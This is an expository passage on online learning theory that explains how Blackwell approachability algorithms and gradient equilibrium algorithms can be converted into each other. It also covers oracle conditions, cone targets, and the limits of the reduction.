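Equilibrium and low regret don't imply each other. Suppose every round has the loss |x|. A learner who alternates between 1 and −1 has an average gradient of 0, but loses 1 per round when x = 0 would have given zero loss. A learner who plays x = 1/√t has regret of only about 2√T, but its average gradient stays at 1.

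*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any approachability algorithm into a gradient equilibrium algorithm, and vice versa. To reach gradient equilibrium with an approachability algorithm, the learner uses −g(x) as the loss vector and the origin as the target. The gradients must have bounded length and must never point inward at points farther than some distance h from the origin. Given a direction θ, the oracle can then return any multiple of θ longer than h.

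A learner who doesn't know h can use longer and longer answers, so that the oracle fails only in early rounds. With m failures, the bound for Blackwell's algorithm is multiplied by at most √(1 + 2m). If h = 1,000 and the answer in round t has length 2ᵗ, there are at most 10 failures and the factor is about 4.6. But by round 30 the answers are longer than a billion, so a company that has to announce them as demand limits can't use them.

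In the other direction, let the target S be a cone. The equilibrium algorithm proposes steering directions in the polar cone, the halfspace oracle turns them into actions, and the algorithm receives −uₜ as its gradient. When the decision set has a boundary, the learner can, under equilibrium, add a correction vector perpendicular to the boundary in each round. For the polar cone, these corrections all lie in S. The algorithm brings the average loss vector close to the average correction, which is also in S. The regret proof, by contrast, shows that the average doesn't overshoot far in any direction.

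Both conversions preserve the order of the error in T, with constants that depend on h and the length of the gradients. Targets that are not cones also need the extra coordinate from Abernethy and colleagues' construction. It is an open question whether an equilibrium algorithm can do without it.

This preserves less than the tight reduction to improper φ-regret does. It converts guarantees that hold for every problem of a given size, but it doesn't show that a game with an unusually fast best rate becomes an equilibrium problem with the same best rate. It also can't always keep the dimension the same, because gradient descent solves every one-dimensional equilibrium problem of this kind at a rate of 1/T, whereas regret per round over points in an interval can't fall faster than 1/√T in the worst case. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues therefore add a coordinate.

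Gradient descent reaches equilibrium with a constant step size, so the regret algorithm that the conversion builds from it can use a step size of 1 without knowing T or the size of the losses. Its regret is still of the best possible order.
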